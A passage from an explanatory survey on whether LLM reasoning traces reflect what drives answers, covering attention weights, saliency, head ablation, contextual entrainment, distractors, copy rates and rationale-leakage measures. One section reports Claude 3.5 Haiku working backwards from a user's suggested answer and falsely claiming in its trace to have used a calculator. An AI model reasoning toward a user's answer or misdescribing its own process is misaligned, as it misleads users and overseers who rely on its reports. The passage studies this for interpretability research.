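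Suppose a head in the train example puts 0.9 of its weight on the "7" in the timetable and 0.1 on the colleague's "5". The table shows how much each position raises the logit of "5" relative to that of "4", counting only the head's direct effect.

| Position | Attention weight | Effect at full weight | Actual contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "7" in the timetable | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| "5" in the colleague's remark | 0.1 | 20 | 2.000 |

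If the rest of the model gives "4" a one-point lead, "5" wins by 2.018 − 1 = 1.018 points, which makes it about 2.8 times as likely as "4". Erasing what the head writes from the "7" still leaves "5" ahead by 1 point, but erasing what it writes from the "5" puts "4" ahead by 0.982. The colleague's guess therefore decided the answer, although a map of the attention weights would suggest that the model had used the timetable.

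The weight of 0.9 on the "7" still has an effect, because the weights sum to one. If it fell to 0.5 and the rest went to the colleague's "5", the contribution from the "5" would rise from 2 to 10. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this effect for the first token of a text, which often receives a large weight although its vector is small. The larger that weight is, the less the other tokens contribute to the head's output.

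Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT, an older model that reads a whole passage at once, gave large weights to the marker that separates two passages, even though the vectors there were small. Those vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger (rank correlation of −0.69). Most other tokens showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). In newer models, the vector at the heavily attended first position is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head, according to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026).

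Direction matters as well as length, because vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors:

$$c_{ij}=a_{ij}\;\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\;\cos(o_i,v_j)$$

Here $v_j$ is the transformed vector $x_jW_{OV}$, and $o_i$ is the combined output of all the heads in the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone accounted for 5.5% of the variation in these contributions, or 45% with the first token left out. Weight and direction together accounted for 83% of the variation among the remaining tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also removed the tokens that each measure ranked as most important and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In all four models they tested, raw attention weights were the worst guide to which tokens mattered.

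A token can matter even when its contribution is small. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's vector towards zero, Llama's predictions got worse. That vector tends to point away from the others and so cancels some of what they add. Their measure also covers only the output of one layer, and later layers can amplify or cancel a contribution before it reaches the answer.

### Saliency as an alternative

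Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers were using attention for this purpose. Most of them wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and input saliency methods are designed to measure this. These methods usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step, where the vectors may already mix information from several words.

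One such method multiplies the gradient of the output by the word's own vector. If *f* is the score of the output and $x_i$ is the input vector of word *i*, then

$$\text{saliency}_i=\nabla_{x_i}f\cdot x_i$$

The gradient alone measures *sensitivity*, which is how much the output would change if the input changed. *Saliency* is how much the actual input contributed. If the output is 3*x* and *x* is zero, the sensitivity is 3 but the saliency is zero. Another method, occlusion, removes a word and measures the change in the output. In the train example, one could blank out the colleague's "5" and measure how much the probability of answering "5 hours" falls.

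Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency also has problems. Removing a word may leave a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is odd. Some saliency methods are unreliable, and even good scores for individual words don't explain how the model combined them. They also think what attention does is worth studying, as long as nobody treats the weights as a measure of importance.

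Gradients are harder to use on models that write long outputs. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can build up over many generated tokens. Gradients also don't always beat attention. *ICE* (2026) reports faithfulness scores of 73.4% for gradients and 59.6% for attention with one model on French text, but 80.4% for gradients and 82.7% for attention with another model on German text.

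Attention weights can be useful when researchers calibrate them against experiments. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave each head a coefficient for how well its attention predicts influence. To set the coefficients, they blocked random parts of the input 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and measured how the probability of the model's output changed. To score a new passage, they multiplied the attention it receives from each head by that head's coefficient and added the results. These scores predicted the effects of removing text about as well as running many new removals for each example, including when the text was part of a reasoning trace. They also did better than a gradient method, but that method measured sensitivity, so the comparison doesn't show how the scores would perform against better saliency methods.

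Reasoning traces make the cause of an answer harder to identify, because the prompt can also influence the answer through words the model has already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for this by tracing influence backwards through the generated tokens. Suppose 10% of the influence on the final answer comes directly from the colleague's "5" and 80% comes from the "5" in trace B, and that 90% of the influence on the "5" in trace B comes from the colleague's. The colleague's total share is then 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, compared with 0.1 if only direct influence is counted.

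### Switching heads off

Masking an attention head, which means switching it off, can show whether the answer depends on it. But removing part of a network often does some damage regardless of what that part does, so the result means little unless it is compared with the effect of masking random heads, as Wu and colleagues did for retrieval heads. Any claim that particular heads cause contextual entrainment needs the same comparison.

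*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared attention with causal effect in reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It measured the attention each sentence received from "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. It also measured each sentence's effect on later sentences by having the model regenerate the rest of the trace many times with and without it. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.22.

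The model solved 64.1% of a set of competition problems with all 1,920 of its heads working. Accuracy fell to 27.7% with 512 receiver heads switched off, and to 37.3% with other heads in the same layers switched off instead. Only 9.6 percentage points of the 36.4-point drop were therefore specific to receiver heads. With 256 heads switched off, the model scored 48.8% without the receiver heads and 52.7% without the other heads, too close to tell apart given the uncertainty in each score.

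The result can also depend on the task. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on heads that seemed to select facts and rules in logic problems. On artificial problems, switching these heads off did more damage than switching off three times as many random heads. On MMLU exam questions, switching off any one type did about as much damage as switching off random heads, and only switching off all types together did clearly more. On other logic tests, the damaged models still wrote text that looked like reasoning. Some of their final answers were right, but mainly because they guessed after an incorrect chain of steps.

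The effect of switching off a head also depends on the method. Setting its output to zero can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. Replacing the output with its average over a set of texts reduces this problem, but the texts must be suitable. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), replacing the outputs of five supposed reasoning heads with averages lowered a mathematics score from about 60 to about 50. Doing the same to five comparison heads lowered it by about as much.

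Switching off an attention head may have little or no effect even if the head matters, because another head can do the same job. Switching off both can then have a large effect, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Token heads and concept heads overlap in this way when a model repeats ordinary English words.

Even a clear result shows only that the model depended on the head, not which words the head was using. To test whether a particular passage mattered, a researcher can leave the head on and block its attention to that passage. In the train example, this would mean blocking attention to the colleague's remark and comparing the result with blocking attention to another sentence of similar length. The block would have to start before the model writes the trace, because otherwise the model might already have copied the "5"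 into it.

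## How irrelevant or wrong statements in the prompt change the reasoning

Suppose the colleague in the train example had offered no guess about the trip and had only mentioned having 5 meetings that day. The number would have nothing to do with the question, but its presence in the prompt would still tend to make "5" a more likely next token. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this effect contextual entrainment. They measured how much a token's logit changes when some other text, the context, comes before the question:

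$$\Delta_w=z_w(\text{context, question})-z_w(\text{question})$$

The model shows entrainment if $\Delta_w$ is positive for a token *w* that appears in the context. Unlike copying by induction heads, entrainment doesn't require a repeated prefix.

### A higher probability for any word in the context

Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters on simple factual questions. They put four kinds of context before each question. The table shows their examples for the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", whose right answer is "orange".

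| Kind of context | Text before the question | Token from the context |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| False | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The first three kinds raised the logit of the token they contained in all five models. These tokens typically had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 without the context, and the context could make them 10 to 100 times as likely. For example, "Promotion" became a more likely answer for the colour of a mango, which the word's meaning cannot explain.

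Meaning does affect the size of the increase. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. When the question was about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised "Asia". These false statements were about a different subject from the question, so they did not conflict with what the model had learned about Greece.

A related statement can also help. Llama-3.1-8B tended to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". When "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" was added before the prompt, the model's top choices became "Spanish", "Spain" and the first part of "Castilian". The added sentence made clear what kind of answer to give, though it did not contain the answer itself. Irrelevant and random contexts slightly lowered the right answer's logit in every model except the one tuned to follow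 instructions.

A large increase in a token's probability may still leave the answer unchanged. On questions about capital cities, adding a distracting statement moved the distracting token from about 1,757th place to about 38th in Llama-3.1-8B's ranking, but the right answer stayed first. The gap between the two tokens' logits narrowed from 10.76 to 7.69, so the right answer went from about 47,000 times as likely as the distracting token to about 2,200 times as likely.

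In a long trace, however, the model picks a token hundreds or thousands of times. Suppose a token has a probability *p* of 0.001 and its logit rises by 3 while all the others stay the same. Its new probability is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{3}}{1-p+p\,e^{3}}\approx 0.020$$

Over 200 independent draws, the chance that the token appears at least once rises from $1-0.999^{200}$, or about 18%, to $1-0.980^{200}$, or about 98%. Real draws are not independent, because each one depends on the text so far, and at many points grammar alone makes the token nearly impossible. But once the token has appeared, it is part of the context and may be more likely to appear again. It may also do no harm, since the trace might mention the 5 meetings only to dismiss them.

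### Whole sentences and larger models

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that entrainment also affects whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. When "Paris is part of France" comes before "Which country is Tokyo in?", the model becomes more likely to respond with the sentence about Paris. Across six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average log-probability per token of such sentences rose by 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely on average. At that rate, a six-token sentence becomes roughly 180,000 times as likely. Part of the increase probably comes from induction, in which the model continues a repeated prefix such as "Paris is". Liu and Chu's measure doesn't separate induction from entrainment.

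These shifts were large enough to change answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which is not trained to follow instructions, answered 79.4% of questions correctly when the prompt contained only the question. Its accuracy fell to 44.7% after a true statement about a different subject, and to 22.4% after a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France". The instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell less, from 79.2% to 73.0% after the true statement and to 55.3% after the false one.

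Making a model larger can reduce one kind of entrainment while increasing another. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from an older family, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The false statements in its prompts directly contradicted the answer. For example, "The capital of Germany is Munich" came before a question about Germany's capital. From the smallest model to the largest, the average boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 logits to 2.30, but the boost to a random token rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they have learned, and that only the copying affects random words because they make no claim to reject.

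The trend for false statements is less certain in newer models. Liu and Chu found that larger models were slightly more prone to repeat a false sentence, but less prone to repeat a true one. They scored whole sentences, while the earlier comparison scored single tokens, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Switching off entrainment heads

To find the attention heads behind entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads a switch. They then used an optimisation procedure to find a small set of heads that, when switched off, most widened the gap between the right answer and the distracting token. The set depended on the type of fact, and across 15 types it ranged from 30 to 110 heads, about 3% to 10% of the total.

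For capital cities, the procedure selected 36 heads. On questions it had not used to select them, a distracting statement raised its token's logit by 4.24 with the heads on and by 0.14 with them off. Switching them off lowered performance on spelling correction and translation by at most 3 percentage points and did not affect simple arithmetic.

These heads promote more than the exact words of the prompt. When "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" came before a question about Nigeria's capital, "Berlin" ranked second among the possible next tokens and "Moscow" fourth. With the 36 heads turned off, "Berlin" fell to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th. "Berlin" was not in the prompt, so the heads apparently also promoted a word the model associates with Germany.

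Liu and Chu added a comparison with random attention heads. They searched for heads separately for 16 types of fact and kept those that appeared in at least half of the sets, which made up 2% to 4% of each model's heads. Switching these heads off reduced the average sentence-level effect from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01.

A true statement about another subject lowered the six models' average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Switching off the shared heads removed nearly half of the entrainment but raised accuracy only to 64.5%, restoring less than a quarter of the loss. Switching off the sets of heads fitted to each type of fact removed almost all of the entrainment but raised accuracy only to 62.1%. It also damaged the models, lowering their accuracy without any context by 6.8 points. These results leave open how much of the harm from irrelevant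 text comes from entrainment.

### Distractors in word problems

A word problem may take several steps to solve, and an irrelevant number can enter the reasoning trace at any of them. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a set of artificial problems called GSM-DC. To make each problem, a program draws a graph of quantities and the calculations that connect them. It then identifies the path to the answer, adds a chosen number of quantities that are not on that path, and turns the graph into sentences.

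In one problem, a campus has 3 supermarkets of one brand, a science park has one more market than that, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the science park has markets. The solver must find the number of meat markets on the campus. The program also inserts the number of supermarkets on another campus and a total that includes the meat markets, neither of which the solver needs. The correct path is to calculate 3 + 1 = 4 markets in the science park, then 4 × 4 = 16 meat markets on the campus. GSM-DC uses only the remainder after dividing by 5 to keep numbers small, so the answer is 1.

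The program has the correct path, so it can check the trace as well as the answer. *Step accuracy* is the share of problems in which every equation in the trace is correct and uses only quantities the trace has already defined. *Path accuracy* is the share in which the trace uses every quantity it needs and no others, regardless of arithmetic mistakes.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps, using 100 problems for each combination of length and number of distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Accuracy declined more steeply on problems with more steps.

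The accuracy of final answers fell less than that of the traces, so checking only the answers would have missed much of the effect. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the worked examples in the prompt, which taught the models the required format. The scoring also matters, because one mistake in a five-step trace counts as a failure, while a guess at the final answer has a one-in-five chance of being right.

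In a further experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, on problems of up to 15 steps without distractors. Its step accuracy was 82.0% on new problems of the same kind but only 35.9% when distractors were added. Its path accuracy with distractors was 41.3%, so most of its failures involved choosing the wrong quantities, and some were arithmetic errors on the right path. When the training problems contained many distractors, step accuracy was 82.3% without distractors and 78.0% with them, so much of the small model's weakness came from its training data. On problems with 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, even the model trained with distractors reached only 18.6% when distractors were present.

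### Weaker support for the right answer

Entrainment raises the logits of words in the irrelevant text, which lowers the right answer's probability because probabilities sum to one. Often the right answer's own logit also falls, which entrainment doesn't explain. In an example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1.

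To find heads involved in this loss, they scored each head *h* on *N* pairs of prompts, with and without irrelevant text:

$$s(h)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_h^{(i)}\max\left(0,\;D_h^{(i)}-\tilde D_h^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $a_h$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, $D_h$ is the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit without that text, and $\tilde D_h$ is the same contribution with the text included. If a head puts 0.4 of its attention on the irrelevant text and its contribution falls from 1.5 to 1.0, that pair adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the head's score before averaging. The heads with the highest scores are called *intrusion heads*.

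Kukreja and colleagues split the output of these heads into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else. In Pythia-6.9B, an irrelevant sentence reduced the combined contribution of twenty such heads to the right answer by 0.66. Almost all of this reduction came from the heads taking less support for the answer from the question, rather than from the irrelevant sentence itself. Most of their increased support for the distracting words, however, came from the irrelevant sentence. The loss of support for the right answer ranged from 0.06 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2.95 in GPT-2 XL, so it may matter much less in some models than in others.

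One remedy is to stop these heads from attending to the irrelevant text at the position where the model predicts the next token. If *P* is what a head takes from the irrelevant text and *U* is what it takes from everything else, the change is

$$P+U\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{U}{1-a_h}$$

Without the irrelevant text, the contribution *P* disappears and the other contributions grow, because the attention weights must still sum to one. If the irrelevant text had received 0.2 of the head's attention, the other contributions become 1.25 times as large.

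Blocking attention in about ten heads in each of four base models, or roughly 1% of all heads, recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on four tasks, including GSM-DC. It also helped when answers included a reasoning trace. On word problems, adding one irrelevant sentence lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 66% to 38%, and blocking the heads' attention raised it to 51%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 64% to 47% and recovered to 59%.

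The benefit is less clear on the single facts that Kukreja and colleagues used to work out the mechanism. On these facts, blocking a related set of twenty heads made the right answer more likely in Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL, but less likely in Llama when the irrelevant passage was long. It made no clear difference in Qwen. The method also requires someone to mark which part of the prompt is irrelevant. When useful and irrelevant text appeared together and the researchers blocked attention to both, the right answer became less likely in three of the five models.

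Intrusion heads seem to be distinct from entrainment heads. None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B were among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. This is not surprising in itself, because two random sets of those sizes would share only 0.7 heads on average. However, 17 of the 20 intrusion heads were in the last third of the model's layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

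### Shorter traces and fewer checks

Irrelevant text can also change how long a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five newer reasoning models olympiad mathematics problems, either alone or after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays. With the passage, Qwen3.5-27B's average trace shrank from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The average trace of gpt-oss-120b shrank from 24,180 tokens to 11,876, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%.

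A shorter trace did not always mean worse answers. The largest reduction in trace length, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered science questions after an unrelated exchange in the same conversation, yet its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

Most of the lost text came after the model's first candidate answer. In traces from Qwen3-32B on easier mathematics problems, the Shakespeare passage shortened the part before that answer by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%. Models often use the later part to check their work or try another method.

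Rodionov and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from that of the trace by taking traces written after irrelevant text, deleting the last 64 tokens, and having the model generate up to 64 tokens in their place with different prompts. The share of traces that ended within those 64 tokens rose from 21% with no irrelevant text in the prompt to 46% with about 16,000 irrelevant tokens. The share of continuations containing "Wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share containing "But" fell from 46% to 20%. Each comparison used the same trace up to the deletion, so the difference came from the prompt.

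Someone reading these traces would have seen little sign of this. The researchers found only brief remarks dismissing the extra text as irrelevant. Such a remark could be correct that the extra text was irrelevant to the problem but leave out how it affected the amount of checking the model did.

Text that resembles the question may instead make traces longer. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added random documents, unrelated conversations or specially written distractors to questions from 11 test sets. They found that traces became longer and accuracy fell as the added text became more similar to the question. Rodionov and colleagues compared irrelevant text with no added text, so the two results don't conflict. A similar passage gives the model more material that looks relevant, and the extra reasoning can then be about the wrong thing.

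Lee and colleagues report average performance losses of up to 80%, but that figure depends heavily on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. For the model with the 80% loss, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, one score fell to 0.8 out of 100. The ordinary average of its 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of about 45%.

They also found that Qwen3-4B-Thinking paid more attention to distracting text when it answered incorrectly. This is only a correlation, and the model may attend to that text more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. The questions came from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which reports that longer reasoning can make distraction worse. On simple counting problems with distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect without reasoning to around 80% with extended reasoning. DeepSeek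 R1 showed no significant change in one of the setups.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the original train example, the colleague's guess is about the question itself, so a model could choose reasoning steps that lead to the guess instead of just copying it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024.

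A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate this cosine directly, but its trace gave the value as 0.8, so that 0.8 × 5 = 4. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so a reader without a calculator might well accept 0.8.

The researchers used an *attribution graph* to study how the model arrived at 0.8. They first trained a substitute for part of the model. It is made of 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea such as a number or an operation. The graph maps how the active features influence one another and the next token. Features for the suggested "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing 4 by 5, and these promoted an answer beginning with "8". The model had worked backwards from the user's answer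 to the intermediate value that would produce it.

Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, because a graph of a substitute model might not describe the original. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model's response away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the trace consistently ended at the new answer.

The same kind of suggestion did not have this effect on an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64. The model always correctly calculated that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, although the trace sometimes included second-guessing. The graph showed the same forward calculation. In these two problems, the suggestion determined the result only when the model could not do the calculation, but two problems are too few to establish a general rule.

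When the prompt gave the cosine problem without a suggested answer, the model wrote in its trace that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers saw no sign in the graph of a real calculation and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though they could not rule out that their method had missed one.

If the trace in the train example ends in 5, the model may have worked backwards from the colleague's guess or simply miscounted. Changing the guess to 6 would help show which, because a miscount would still give 5.

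Lindsey and colleagues use the cosine case to show that such reasoning can occur, not to estimate how often it does. They chose an artificial problem and already suspected what they would find. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because their method takes the model's attention patterns as given, they could trace what happened to the suggested "4" but could not explain why the model attended to it.

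## What a rationale that repeats the prompt tells its reader

Most readers cannot follow what happens inside a model, but anyone with both the prompt and the reasoning trace can measure how much of the prompt the trace repeats.

### The copy rate

The *copy rate* is the share of a trace's word sequences that also occur in the prompt. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, call it the overlap rate and calculate it for sequences of *n* tokens. If the trace *y* has *m* tokens, and $N_n(x)$ is the set of all *n*-token sequences in the prompt *x*, then

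$$\text{copy rate}_n=\frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1}\mathbf{1}\big[(y_i,\dots,y_{i+n-1})\in N_n(x)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the sequence starting at position *i* occurs in the prompt and 0 if it doesn't.

In the train example, the copy rate is the share of a trace's three-token sequences that also occur in the prompt, counting each word, number and symbol as one token and ignoring capitals and full stops. Trace A has 14 tokens and so 12 sequences. Six of them occur in the prompt, from "train leaves at" to "arrives at 7", so its copy rate is 50%. Trace B has the same six matches plus "the trip takes", "trip takes 5" and "takes 5 hours", so 9 of its 12 sequences match and its copy rate is 75%.

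The unsound trace has the higher rate here only because of how the two traces are worded. The table adds a version of trace A that quotes the colleague before doing the subtraction and a version of trace B that paraphrases the colleague's guess.

| Trace | Sound? | Matches | Copy rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| "The train leaves at 3 and arrives at 7. 7 − 3 = 4." | Yes | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| "A train leaves at 3 and arrives at 7. A colleague thinks the trip takes 5 hours. 7 − 3 = 4." | Yes | 15 of 20 | 75% |
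| "The train leaves at 3 and arrives at 7. The trip takes 5 hours." | No | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| "The train leaves at 3 and arrives at 7. The journey lasts five hours." | No | 6 of 12 | 50% |

At either rate, one trace is sound and the other is not. These traces are invented, so the figures only illustrate the measure.

Fang and colleagues measured copy rates in seven reasoning models. They used GSM-Infinite, a set of word problems that each take 10 to 20 calculations, with the relevant facts scattered through a long text full of other numbers. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the three-token copy rate ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. The rate rose in every model as the prompts got longer. At 64,000 tokens, it was 29.7% for Claude, up from 20.0%, and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus, up from 41.5%.

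Some of that rise could be chance, because a longer prompt contains more sequences to match. But chance is unlikely to explain matches of ten tokens in a row, which made up 52.7% of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's traces at the longest prompt length. Claude's rate may be low partly because Anthropic usually shows summaries instead of unfiltered traces.

Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. On the longest prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 55% to 64% of the problems when its ten-token copy rate was below 40%. At higher rates, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while its traces grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. In a different test, a Qwen3.5 model had to find the three most frequent words in a long list of nonsense words. It copied the list until it reached its token limit and never gave an answer. Copying may result from failure as well as cause it,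 since a model may keep reproducing text because it hasn't found the relevant facts.

It also matters which parts of the prompt a trace copies. The program that generates GSM-Infinite records which sentences are needed to solve each problem, so Fang and colleagues could calculate separate copy rates for relevant sentences and filler. When DeepSeek answered correctly, its traces copied more of the relevant sentences and less of the filler than when it answered incorrectly. Five of the other six models also copied more selectively when they were right. The exception was Claude, which copied too little for the comparison to mean much.

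They then used the two rates in training. When they rewarded Qwen3.5-9B only for correct answers, it averaged 78.5 on four long-document tests. Adding a reward for copying relevant text lowered the average to 73.4, because the model copied more of everything. Adding only a penalty for copying filler lowered it to 72.0. Using both raised it to 81.3.

In the train example, separate rates would penalize trace B for copying the colleague's sentence, but only if someone had first marked that sentence as irrelevant.

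Many traces begin by restating the question, which may help the model answer correctly. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, found such restatements in 71% to 86% of the traces that three open reasoning models wrote for grade-school word problems. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 63.8% of the problems right when it restated the question and 57.2% when it did not, but the two groups of problems may have differed in difficulty.

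A further experiment avoids that weakness. Hao and colleagues took traces that had led to wrong answers, cut them in half, and let the model continue either directly or after the added words "now I need to look back at the question again:". The added words raised accuracy from 15.9% to 26.2% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.3% to 29.3% for Qwen3-8B. The base version of Qwen3-8B, which is not trained in reasoning, stayed at 10.6%. They did not test any other interruption, such as an instruction to check the arithmetic, so part of the gain may have come from prompting the model to reconsider.

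### Simulatability and label leakage

A rationale can give away the answer as well as repeat the prompt. This causes trouble for *simulatability*, a common measure of how informative a rationale is. An observer, either a person or another model, tries to predict the answer a model gave. Simulatability is how much more often the observer succeeds with the rationale than without it:

$$\text{simulatability}=\text{Acc}(\hat y\mid x,r)-\text{Acc}(\hat y\mid x)$$

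Here $x$ is the question, $r$ is the rationale and $\hat y$ is the model's answer, which may be wrong. If an observer correctly predicts 60% of the model's answers from the questions alone and 90% when also given the rationales, the rationales raise the observer's accuracy by 30 percentage points.

The rationale "The answer is 5 hours" would let an observer predict the model's answer every time, although it gives no reason for it. This is label leakage. In machine learning, a label is the answer assigned to an example. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for the problem by testing whether the observer could predict the answer from the rationale alone, without the question. They sorted rationales into those that passed this test, which they called leaking, and those that did not. They then calculated the gain in each group and averaged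 the two:

$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\,(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}}+\text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak. The observer's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% with the leaking rationales and from 60% to 65% with the other 20. The ordinary gain is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5 = 29 points. The adjusted score is (35 + 5)/2 = 20 points, because it weights the two groups equally.

Leaking in this sense does not make a rationale bad. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and about 97% of the time on e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Even trace A leaks, so the adjustment can't distinguish a rationale that only states its conclusion from one that also gives reasons for it. The adjustment also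 fails if every rationale leaks, because the non-leaking group is then empty.

### How RORA discounts leaked answers

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure designed to ignore words that leak the answer and score the rest of the rationale. One of their examples is a yes-or-no question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A human-written rationale is "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." An empty rationale might be "The answer is True", or the question reworded as a statement that he could ride one.

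RORA first identifies words that leak the answer. Jiang and colleagues trained a small, simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone. They chose a weak model because it can pick up on words like "True" but cannot follow an argument. They then used integrated gradients, a saliency method, to measure how much each token contributed to the model's predictions, averaged these contributions over the whole dataset, and marked the tokens above a threshold.

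Another model then rewrites the marked words once for each possible answer. In the horse example, one copy of the rationale might end with "True" and another with "False", while the facts about people and horses stay the same. Both copies are still labeled with the correct answer, "True".

Finally, a larger model learns to predict the correct answer from the question and the rationale, using all the copies. Its training includes a penalty that pushes it to find one way of predicting that works equally well on every set of copies. The rewritten words point to different answers in different copies, so the model has to rely on what they have in common. RORA's score compares this model with one that sees only the question:

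$$S=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\Phi}(y\mid x,r)-\log p_{\Theta}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $p_\Phi$ is its probability from the model that receives the rationale, and $p_\Theta$ is its probability from the model that does not. If a rationale raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.50 to 0.56, its score is ln(0.56/0.50), or about 0.11.

The table shows average scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The scores come from three measures, which are RORA, the leakage-adjusted score, and the plain gain in accuracy from adding a rationale. These measures use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

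| Rationale | RORA | Leakage-adjusted | Plain gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facts written by people | 0.115 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| The same facts plus "The answer is True" or "False" | 0.119 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Question and answer restated as a sentence | 0.043 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| "The answer is True" or "False" alone | 0.038 | undefined | 0.406 |

The plain gain gives the bare answer a score about three times as high as the facts, and adding the facts to the answer doesn't change that score. The leakage-adjusted score ranks the restated question above the facts. RORA gives the facts nearly the same score with or without the answer attached, and scores the bare answer and the restated question much lower.

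RORA also agreed with people better than REV, an earlier measure based on the same kind of probability comparison. Jiang and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each rationale supported the answer and how much it added beyond the question and answer. For individual rationales, the correlation with these ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. The correction mattered less for ranking the four language models that wrote the rationales, since the plain gain ranked them in the same order as RORA.

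RORA's scores depend on how strongly it penalises reliance on leaking words. If the penalty is too strong, the evaluating model also ignores useful content, and all the scores fall towards zero. RORA also doesn't check whether a rationale is true or consistent. It measures how well a rationale supports the correct answer, so a high score doesn't show whether the rationale describes how any model reached that answer.

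In reasoning traces, a correction that works on words also has no clear way to treat a token that both reveals the answer and forms part of the argument. In trace A, the "4" gives away the answer, but it is also the result of the subtraction, so removing it would remove the last step.

### Language models as observers

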